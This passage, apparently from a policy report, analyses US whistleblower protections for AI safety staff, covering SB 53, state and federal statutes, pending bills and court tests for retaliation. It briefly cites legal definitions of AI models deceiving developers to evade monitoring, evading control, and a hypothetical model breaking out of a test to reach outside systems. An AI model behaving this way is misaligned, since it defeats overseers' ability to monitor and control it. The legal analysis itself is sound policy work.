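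This is compatible with Beri and Baker's finding that at least 87% of whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part in only 27% of cases. Someone can act out of conscience and still be unable to afford to report without compensation. Few people in Beri and Baker's sample could have claimed a reward, but they also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could, and who still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. They recognise, too, that talking about conscience is safer for a whistleblower's reputation than talking about money.

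### Contract terms that work without a court

Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism and OpenAI's old exit terms raised the question of whether a clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. The closest evidence concerns noncompete clauses, which bar employees from leaving for a competitor. Some states, including California, refuse to enforce most of them.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, uses a survey of about 11,500 US workers. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who did move were less likely to join a competitor, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. There was no sign that these workers received fewer job offers, but many said the clause was an important reason for turning a competitor down. Workers who thought their employer might sue were more likely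 to give this reason.

*Subjective Beliefs About Contract Enforceability*, a follow-up by Prescott and Starr, found that workers tend to believe their noncompetes are enforceable even where they aren't, and that informing them of the law changed many of these beliefs. So the effect seems to depend on what employees think the company could do to them. A company's statement that it won't enforce a clause should help, but only employees who hear about it and believe it.

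The first study can't prove that the clauses caused people to stay, because employers choose whom to ask for a noncompete and may choose people who would have stayed anyway. A noncompete is also fairly precise, so an employee who has signed one knows what it forbids, and she may overestimate the chance of a lawsuit. If she could instead be dismissed for a "breach of trust", she may not know what counts as one. That could make her more cautious, or the phrase could be so general that she forgets about it.

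Research on confidentiality agreements applies more directly to safety staff. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped companies from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct. After the laws took effect, reviews from those states became more negative on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. This suggests that the agreements had discouraged criticism.

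This tests whether people say more when the law narrows a restriction on their speech, and it seems they do. But the laws followed intense publicity about sexual harassment, which may have made people more willing to complain. An anonymous review also carries much less risk than a conversation with METR. The laws limited what companies could forbid people to say, but did not change the grounds for dismissal.

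### Protection and false reports

Employers sometimes object that strong protection will encourage false reports, because an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could accuse her manager and claim protection. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment for *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). Participants played managers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Some employees could get protection easily, because it depended on what they said they believed, while for others it depended on the facts.

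When protection was easy to get, people filed more reports, both true and false. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. For example, if prosecutors went from receiving 10 true reports and 2 false ones to receiving 15 true and 10 false, they would have more true reports, but the chance that any one report was true would fall from 83% to 60%. Tying protection to the facts reduced these problems.

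The experiment supports the claim that protection makes people more willing to speak. It also gives employers a reason to fear protection that anyone can claim. OpenAI's policy is this broad, covering any reasonable safety concern raised in good faith. But stricter conditions would work badly for safety staff. In the laboratory a manager had either broken the rules or not, whereas a researcher who thinks a test is too weak may be unable to prove it until something goes wrong. Protecting only provable reports would leave out early, uncertain concerns, which managers can deal with most easily.

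Outside the laboratory, a George Washington University study cited by AIWI examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer material lawsuits. The reports may have let managers fix problems early, or people may be more willing to speak up at well-run companies. The results show little sign that false reports overwhelm useful ones.

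### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

Most of the behavioural studies found that people speak up more when doing so puts them at less risk. Workers complained more when dismissal would cost them less, reviewers criticised more when the law narrowed confidentiality agreements, and laboratory participants reported more when they had protection. None of the studies provides an estimate that could be applied to a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, because she typically has far more to lose than the workers studied, and much of it may be in shares she can't yet sell. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that most OpenAI staff could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them, and so may not feel secure enough to leak. This is a journalist's reasoning rather than a measurement, though the unemployment study's findings are consistent with it.

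Her wealth could also make her braver, because someone who has sold shares worth millions can live without a salary. AI safety researchers can also often find another job. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the right-to-warn letter under their own names after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. Neel Nanda signed while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a team there. The high rates of career damage among famous whistleblowers may therefore overstate the risk to researchers who are in demand. They are less likely to overstate the risk to junior staff or people whose visas depend on their employer.

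Even highly educated staff may not recognize an unenforceable clause. In AIWI's survey, many respondents did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. Hundreds of people at OpenAI reportedly signed exit agreements that the company later abandoned.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a vague dismissal clause. Starr, Prescott and Bishara compared people who had a restrictive clause with people who didn't, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied changes in the cost of dismissal while the grounds for it stayed the same. To test the effect directly, researchers could randomly assign AI company staff to read one of two contracts. One would allow dismissal for a breach of trust, and the other would list the specific disclosures that could lead to dismissal. The researchers would then ask each person whether they would tell an outside evaluator about a worrying test result.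 This would measure only what people say they would do. For better evidence, a company could introduce a clearer rule in some teams before others and count the concerns each team raised.

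## Which disclosures US law protects

In the United States, a dismissed employee's chance of winning a legal claim (r in the decision model) and the sum she would recover (R) depend on which statute covers her report. No single federal law protects whistleblowers in the private sector, so a safety researcher has to rely on state statutes and a few federal laws written for other purposes. Each law limits who is protected, what they can report and who they can report it to.

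### California's general statute

Most people who work on frontier models are in California, as LawAI notes, and the state's main whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. According to Shouse Law Group's *California Labor Code § 1102.5*, the section protects employees in any industry who reasonably believe, even mistakenly, that their information discloses a violation of a statute or regulation. They may give the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

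The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company can't defend punishing a safety researcher for reporting a breach by saying that she was only doing her job. An employer also may not punish someone because it believes she may disclose a violation in the future. A researcher dismissed after talking to METR might therefore have a claim if she could show that her managers dismissed her because they feared she would take evidence of a violation to a regulator.

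An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The employee receives that penalty under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), but the text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) did not specify a recipient. The hypothetical researcher dismissed without cause after 18 months loses $1.4 million, so a single $10,000 penalty would replace less than 1% of her loss. How much she recovered would depend almost entirely on the damages, and on whether a court counted her unvested shares.

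The section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer could claim that much of what its safety staff know is a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues argue that the result of a safety test, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be a trade secret even if the testing method is. A researcher would be safer reporting the result without the method.

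The section's main gap is the one that LawAI's biological weapon example shows: it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

### What SB 53 adds

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), partly fills this gap by making more conduct illegal. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Newer models have probably brought other companies under the law since.

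A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because these are legal duties, any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one can report it under section 1102.5. For example, if a company skips a test that its plan requires before release, an employee can report the violation. The company can still drop the test from the plan, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

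SB 53 also protects reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken, through a new section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. FindLaw lists this section as current on 1 January 2026. It protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as a death caused by losing control of a model, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

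The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes. Most safety staff would probably qualify, but an engineer who finds a problem by chance might not. Contractors and outside evaluators don't qualify, so Ryan Greenblatt could not have used the section while METR was paying him to study OpenAI's agents.

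The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

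- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The researcher with the biological weapon result fits this definition fairly well, unless people could find substantially similar information elsewhere. But if her tests instead showed that the model could help hackers shut down hospitals, she would probably fall outside it, no matter how many patients might die, because people would direct the attack. She would also fall outside it if she expected the model to contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, none of which killed or injured more than 50 people.

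Early and uncertain concerns fit the definition worst. Korbak and Balesni worried that people would be less able to supervise models whose reasoning they couldn't read. Loss of control is on the list, but linking a less readable model to a specific danger of more than 50 casualties takes several inferences, and a court might not accept all of them. Korbak also argued with a vice president about METR's access to OpenAI. Even if she had authority over him, he would have had to show that he disclosed a qualifying danger or a violation, and a request for a wider inquiry may be neither.

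A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the law leaves unclear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The state's Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list, although it receives the companies' incident reports and must accept reports from the public. An employee who warned that office about a danger that broke no law would have a weaker claim than one who called the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

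The Attorney General may also be unable to act on such a warning. The Institute for Law & AI sees no clear mandate for him to intervene when nobody has broken the law. In the decision model, this uncertainty lowers V, the value of speaking, even for someone who feels safe.

Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports a sincere concern without reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and fired, and have no claim under section 1107.1.

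The most valuable remedy may be an injunction, a court order that could stop or reverse a dismissal while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. If it kept the researcher in her job, her unvested shares, the largest part of what she stands to lose, would presumably keep vesting. But a temporary order can't stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, and the company would describe a breach of trust as unrelated.

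SB 53 also lets employees who win their cases recover legal fees, and it sets a burden of proof that favours employees. Luskin criticises the law for not spelling out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects litigation over what employees can recover. The law's penalties of up to $1 million apply to large developers that breach their duties on safety plans, statements and incident reports, but not to retaliation.

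### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected many more people, covering any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee confirms that the bill became narrower in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns".

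Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had warned that insiders could cause public relations and economic harm by revealing proprietary information. He thought that if too many people were protected, more of them would use the protection unfairly. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. Some early supporters were disappointed. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover hazards that don't violate any law.

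The final text uses its list of critical safety incidents to determine which employees are protected. Those employees may report future dangers without waiting for someone to be hurt, although the threshold for those dangers is high. The investigation therefore overstates one of its criticisms when it reports that, short of a predicted catastrophe or a violation of law, employees are protected only after someone has been hurt.

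The final law protects fewer people than the early draft that LawAI analysed, but it covers a somewhat wider range of reports. The draft protected reports of a danger only if it threatened more than 100 people, and reports of corporate wrongdoing only if they concerned false or misleading statements about managing the risk. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 people and covers reports of any violation of the new duties.

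### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) would have banned retaliation. Employees rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

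A researcher in New York who believes that a model will help somebody kill a dozen people has better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that New York's section 740 protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of victims. She can report to a supervisor or a public body, though she must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body. According to JD Supra, the protection extends to independent contractors. She has two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial, and Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists punitive damages and compensation for future lost pay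 among the remedies.

Illinois has both kinds of law. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act protects covered employees who report violations of it or a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California already requires all of these, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an improvement on California's law.

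McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act. The general statute may be more useful to AI staff than the new one, because it protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Its remedies include reinstatement and back pay. However, the best-known frontier developers are headquartered outside New York and Illinois, so those states' laws cover only the staff who work there.

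### Federal laws that reach AI staff

Federal protection depends mostly on whether an employee can describe her concern as fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud. They may report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and can win reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so the act covers their staff. Anthropic's staff would gain this protection when its listing takes effect, and OpenAI's would not have it while the company stays private.

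The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects employees who report possible securities violations to the SEC, including employees of private companies. An employee who wins a retaliation claim gets double back pay. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she can also receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. No other law now in force comes as close to covering what a well-paid researcher would lose, but it applies only if her report concerns a possible securities violation.

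The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct such reports, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers based part of their 2024 complaint on it. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so a dismissed employee would have to bring her own claim under one of the two Acts.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from lawsuits and prosecution for revealing trade secrets in some circumstances. The immunity applies if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they file it in court under seal. The Act doesn't forbid their employer to dismiss them. It also doesn't cover telling METR or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

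The National Labor Relations Act, which the NLRB enforces, gives employees other than supervisors the right to act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union. OpenAI staff who jointly objected to exit terms that threatened their equity would have had a good case that the dispute concerned working conditions. The 394 who signed the petition for slower AI development have a weaker case, because their demand mainly affects the public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute. An employer might cite that ruling against a researcher who publicly calls its model dangerous. If she won, the usual remedy would be reinstatement and back pay, without punitive damages.

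### How contracts weaken these laws

LawAI warns that companies can use broad confidentiality agreements to neutralise a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes those agreements unenforceable. As with noncompetes, even an unenforceable agreement may deter people who don't know the law from speaking up.

Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports, but doesn't mention contracts. LawAI thought that the same wording in the early draft of SB 53 would probably not cover an individual confidentiality agreement. The final version of SB 53 adds contracts. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that stops covered employees from making the reports that SB 53 protects. It also may not enter into a contract that stops them from reporting other violations under section 1102.5, but this second ban doesn't mention enforcing existing contracts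 or staff who aren't covered employees.

There is another gap in protection for warnings that reveal trade secrets. SB 53's protection for reports of danger has no trade-secret exception like the one in section 1102.5, so a covered employee who includes a secret design detail in a warning to the Attorney General should be protected from dismissal. But if the danger involves no violation of law, the federal immunity doesn't apply, and the company might sue her for revealing the secret. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether such a lawsuit counts.

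These rules concern promises made in advance, but an employee who signs a general release after her dismissal usually gives up her retaliation claim. The hypothetical researcher would choose between $100,000 in severance and a lawsuit worth $200,000 on average (a 20% chance of $1 million), before legal fees. Many people would take the severance. She could still report the danger after signing, because Rule 21F-17 and the state laws restrict what a company can do to stop her.

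An arbitration agreement requires the employee to bring disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be cheaper and faster, but it is usually confidential, so colleagues may never learn whether the company retaliated. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee can't waive her rights by any agreement, and an arbitration agreement made before the dispute doesn't bind her. Luskin points out that SB 53 has no such rule. California would have trouble adding one because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements, but Congress could enact one.

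### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced such a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger that AI poses to the public.

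In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger the defining feature of Grassley's bill. Government employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might break out of a test and reach Hugging Face's systems, and had warned the government. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but to be protected the employee would also have needed to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under Grassley's bill, a smaller danger would be enough. It is unclear whether the bill would protect someone who reports a danger before the company has had time to respond, because the company may not yet have failed to act.

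The bill would protect reports inside the company and to the government. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where she could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. No agreement could waive these rights, including an arbitration clause signed before the dispute. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting, and double back pay might be much less than a researcher's lost equity if a court did not count unvested shares as pay.

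In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Sayidali and colleagues also mention a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

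### Could federal law displace the state protections?

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. In December 2025 President Trump directed the US attorney general, by executive order, to sue to overturn state AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws by itself, but Congress could override them.

One proposal came from Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly criticised the draft, says it would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluations. He thinks this would have undone most of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the draft's preemption language.

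A federal law of this kind could weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers. If California could no longer require a developer to publish and follow a safety plan, an employee who saw the company ignore its plan would have no state violation to report. She would still be protected if she reported a catastrophic danger, provided section 1107.1 remained in force. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably remain in force because they cover every industry, but section 1102.5 would again do little for employees who report dangers that break no law.

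A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, seems likely to displace fewer state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to displace only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill itself. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

### Five acts

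The table shows how these laws apply to a safety researcher who learns that a model could help make a biological weapon. In this example, she is a covered employee under SB 53, her belief is reasonable and she reveals no trade secrets. The column for New York and Illinois refers to their general whistleblower statutes.

An employee's protection depends more on whom she tells than on how serious the danger is. Talking to METR is the worst case for safety staff, because it may be part of their job but no law in the table protects it as whistleblowing. If the company had approved the conversation, that approval would be her main defence, but an at-will employer could still dismiss her.

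| What she does | California | New York and Illinois | Federal law now | Grassley's bill, if passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticises the release on an internal channel | Protected only if she discloses a catastrophic danger or a violation, and someone with the right authority is on the channel | Protected only if she discloses a serious danger or a violation to a supervisor | Usually unprotected, unless staff act together over working conditions or she reports fraud at a listed company | Protected only if she discloses a qualifying danger or violation to someone with authority |
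| Reports the catastrophic risk to her manager | Protected | Protected | Unprotected unless she also reports fraud at a listed company | Probably protected |
| Reports the risk to a regulator | Protected if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority; other state agencies only if she reports a violation | Protected, though in New York she must usually try to tell her employer first | Protected if she reports a possible securities violation to the SEC | Probably protected |
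| Tells an outside evaluator | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| Posts about the risk in public | Unprotected | Unprotected | Usually unprotected, unless staff act together over working conditions | Probably unprotected |

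## How US courts test an employer's stated reason

When a dismissed researcher alleges retaliation and her employer cites a breach of trust, a court has to decide why the managers dismissed her, usually without a document that settles the question. The result often depends on which side has the burden of proof and how strong that proof must be. US laws differ on both points, and their tests help only employees whose reports are legally protected.

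### The McDonnell Douglas test

In many employment cases, courts use a three-step test that the US Supreme Court set out in 1973 in McDonnell Douglas v. Green, a discrimination case. An employee claiming retaliation first shows that she made a protected report, that her employer then punished her, and that the two are linked. Next, the employer must offer evidence of a legitimate reason, but it doesn't have to prove that this was the real one. Finally, the employee must prove that the stated reason was a pretext for retaliation.

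The last step is hard because an employer's honest mistake does not count as a pretext. The Supreme Court of California noted in Guz's case that an employer's true reasons need not be wise or correct. A researcher who proves that she never leaked anything may still lose if her managers sincerely believed she had.

Wallen Lawson, who stocked a manufacturer's paint in hardware stores, lost at this step. According to *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022), he alleged that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had requested, so that the stores would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to an ethics hotline and told the supervisor he wouldn't do it. PPG eventually ended the practice but left the supervisor in charge of evaluating Lawson. Lawson was also missing sales targets, and some months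 later PPG dismissed him on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's own manager. A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson had too little evidence that PPG was using his poor performance as a pretext.

### California's two-stage test

On appeal, the federal court asked the Supreme Court of California whether the judge had used the right test, and it answered that he had not. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets a two-stage test for claims under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. The employee must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons". The state's standard jury instructions describe clear and convincing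 proof as showing that something is highly probable.

The employee therefore doesn't have to show that her employer's reason was false. Justice Kruger explained that the McDonnell Douglas test is designed to find a single true reason, so it is poorly suited to mixed-motive cases, where an employer had both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one. Under section 1102.6, an employee can get past the first stage even if the employer's stated reason was genuine. PPG objected that too many meritless claims would go to trial. The court replied that an employer can still end a case before trial if it has strong enough evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

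Suppose jurors think there is a 70% chance that a researcher's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She has met her burden. The company would win if it had to show only that it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway, but it must show that this is "highly probable". Courts don't attach a number to that phrase, though 60% is surely too low, so the company loses.

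SB 53, California's frontier AI law, uses the same two-stage test for covered employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's section 740 protects reports of smaller dangers than SB 53 does, but researchers there may find their cases harder to prove because courts have generally applied the McDonnell Douglas test to section 740 claims.

### Intent without hostility

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, has a two-stage test almost identical to California's. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, sued under the Act after the bank dismissed him. He had told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor recommended removing him despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS says it dismissed him to cut costs.

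A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee doesn't need to prove retaliatory intent, which it took to mean something like hostility. For example, a manager who likes a researcher but dismisses her because her report upset an important customer has still treated her worse for reporting.

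The California court, by contrast, said in Lawson's case that employees must prove retaliatory intent. The two rulings probably differ less than their wording suggests, because the California court did not require hostility and accepted that one retaliatory reason among several is enough. Justice Alito, agreeing with the result in Murray's case, added that an employee must still show an intent to discriminate.

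The courts then disagreed about how much a report has to contribute to a dismissal. The trial judge had told Murray's jury that his report counted if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), a majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found this too broad and threw out the verdict again. The majority reasoned that if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, the report has affected how the dismissal came about without helping to cause it. Most other federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have used the broader phrase, though not when ruling on jury instructions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in November 2025. A Google employee who reports fraud might therefore have an easier case in California than in New York.

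### The 90-day presumption

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), in force since January 2024, also creates "a rebuttable presumption in favor of the employee's claim" when an employer retaliates within 90 days of a protected act. Equal Rights Advocates, a group that campaigns for workers, says the state's Labor Commissioner previously could not pursue many retaliation claims because workers struggled to show their employer's motive.

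Lawyers describe the presumption's scope differently. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Whistleblower Retaliation in California* treats it as covering any protected disclosure, while Hinshaw's *The 12 Days of California Labor and Employment Series* gives complaints about wages and equal pay as its examples. The wording supports the broader reading, because the presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct described in several other parts of the code, including the chapter that contains section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 itself does not include the presumption, so an employee would be wise to sue under both sections.

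SB 53's protection for reports of danger is in a new chapter that section 98.6 does not mention, so a researcher who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law may not get the presumption. She has a better claim to it if she also reports that the company skipped a test its published safety plan requires, because she is then reporting a violation.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason, though the law doesn't specify how much evidence is needed. If the employer waits until day 91 to act, the presumption no longer applies and the employee has to prove the connection.

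### Evidence about the real reason

Courts accept timing as evidence of retaliation, and Murray lost his job about a month after his second report. But the US Supreme Court held in 2001 that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with a plan it was already considering. Timing is also weaker evidence for safety staff than for most employees, because someone who raises concerns every week will have raised one shortly before being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

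An employer that changes its explanation for a dismissal strengthens the employee's evidence. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that jurors who find an employer's explanation false may, but need not, infer that the employer is hiding an unlawful motive. A company that first cites "mishandling information" and later names the document has only added detail to a consistent explanation, but one that switches from poor performance to a security breach will have to explain the change.

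Most private employers in the United States don't have to give written reasons for a dismissal, so the lack of written reasons proves little by itself. But an employer with nothing in writing from before the employee's report has to rely on the memories of managers who have an interest in the result. Gordon Rees advises employers to record their reasons at the time. PPG had done this, with evaluation scores and a performance improvement plan, but the supervisor Lawson had accused was present for all but the first evaluation, so a jury might reasonably trust the sales figures more than the scores.

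If a company skips a step it usually takes, such as interviewing the accused person, that can suggest someone had already decided on the outcome. This argument works only if the company has an established procedure. In its published policy, OpenAI promises a fair process but does not commit to providing a written allegation or a chance to answer the findings, so a dismissed employee would need to show what the company does in practice.

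The treatment of comparable colleagues is often the most persuasive evidence because it bears most directly on the question the court has to answer. In Murray's case, the Supreme Court described that question as whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. The employer holds the records that might answer it, so the employee has to obtain them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. Even with those records, there may be too few cases to compare, since a safety team of 30 people might have had only two dismissals in its history.

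An employee must also show that somebody involved in the dismissal knew or suspected that she had made a report. Murray's jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who contributed to it. She told them to consider whether anyone who knew of his report had affected the decision because of it. The same question could arise at an AI developer if a security team investigated an employee without knowing that she had complained about the vice president who requested the investigation. An employee who reported anonymously, and whose anonymity held, will struggle to prove that her managers were punishing her for the report.

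### How a vague ground fares in court

A vague ground like "lack of integrity" helps an employer most under the McDonnell Douglas test, where the employee has to disprove it. But the US Supreme Court held in 1981 that even under this test, the employer's explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, so that the employee has a fair chance to answer it. The employer will therefore have to say what the employee did. If it first does so in court, the employee can argue that its lawyers found the reason after the dismissal.

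Under California's test, a vague reason is more of a problem for the employer, which must show that it would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but made no report. An employer has a strong case if it has dismissed five people under a rule that anyone who describes an unreleased model on a private messaging app loses their job. If it dismisses people for lacking integrity, it must first explain what it means by that and then show that it has judged others the same way.

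But a vague ground for dismissal, such as a lack of integrity, also makes it harder for the employee to find comparable colleagues. If she points to a man who used the same app and kept his job, the company can reply that he was frank about it and she was not. Integrity is so broad that almost any difference between two employees could be relevant.

An employer that cites "breach of trust" takes an additional risk, because managers may have lost trust in the employee when she reported them. If a vice president testifies that he could no longer trust a researcher after she called the Attorney General, he has admitted that her report contributed to the dismissal. Because his loss of trust stems from the report, the company would then need an independent reason for dismissing her.

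### Whistleblowers who break rules

An employee who reports a danger can still face consequences for unrelated misconduct. But under California's test, the employer can't win just by showing that she broke a rule. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, quotes a ruling that a legitimate reason isn't enough, because an employer might have one even if it acted mainly for illegitimate ones. The employer must prove that it would have dismissed her "anyway at that time". A company that would have warned her and then dismissed her for a second offence six months later doesn't meet this standard.

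The employer also cannot win by attacking the employee's motives for reporting. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), only the content of a disclosure determines whether the law protects it. An employee who expects to be dismissed and hurries to report a violation is protected as long as she has reasonable cause to believe there was one. However, an employer that recorded its concerns about her before the report can use those records to show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

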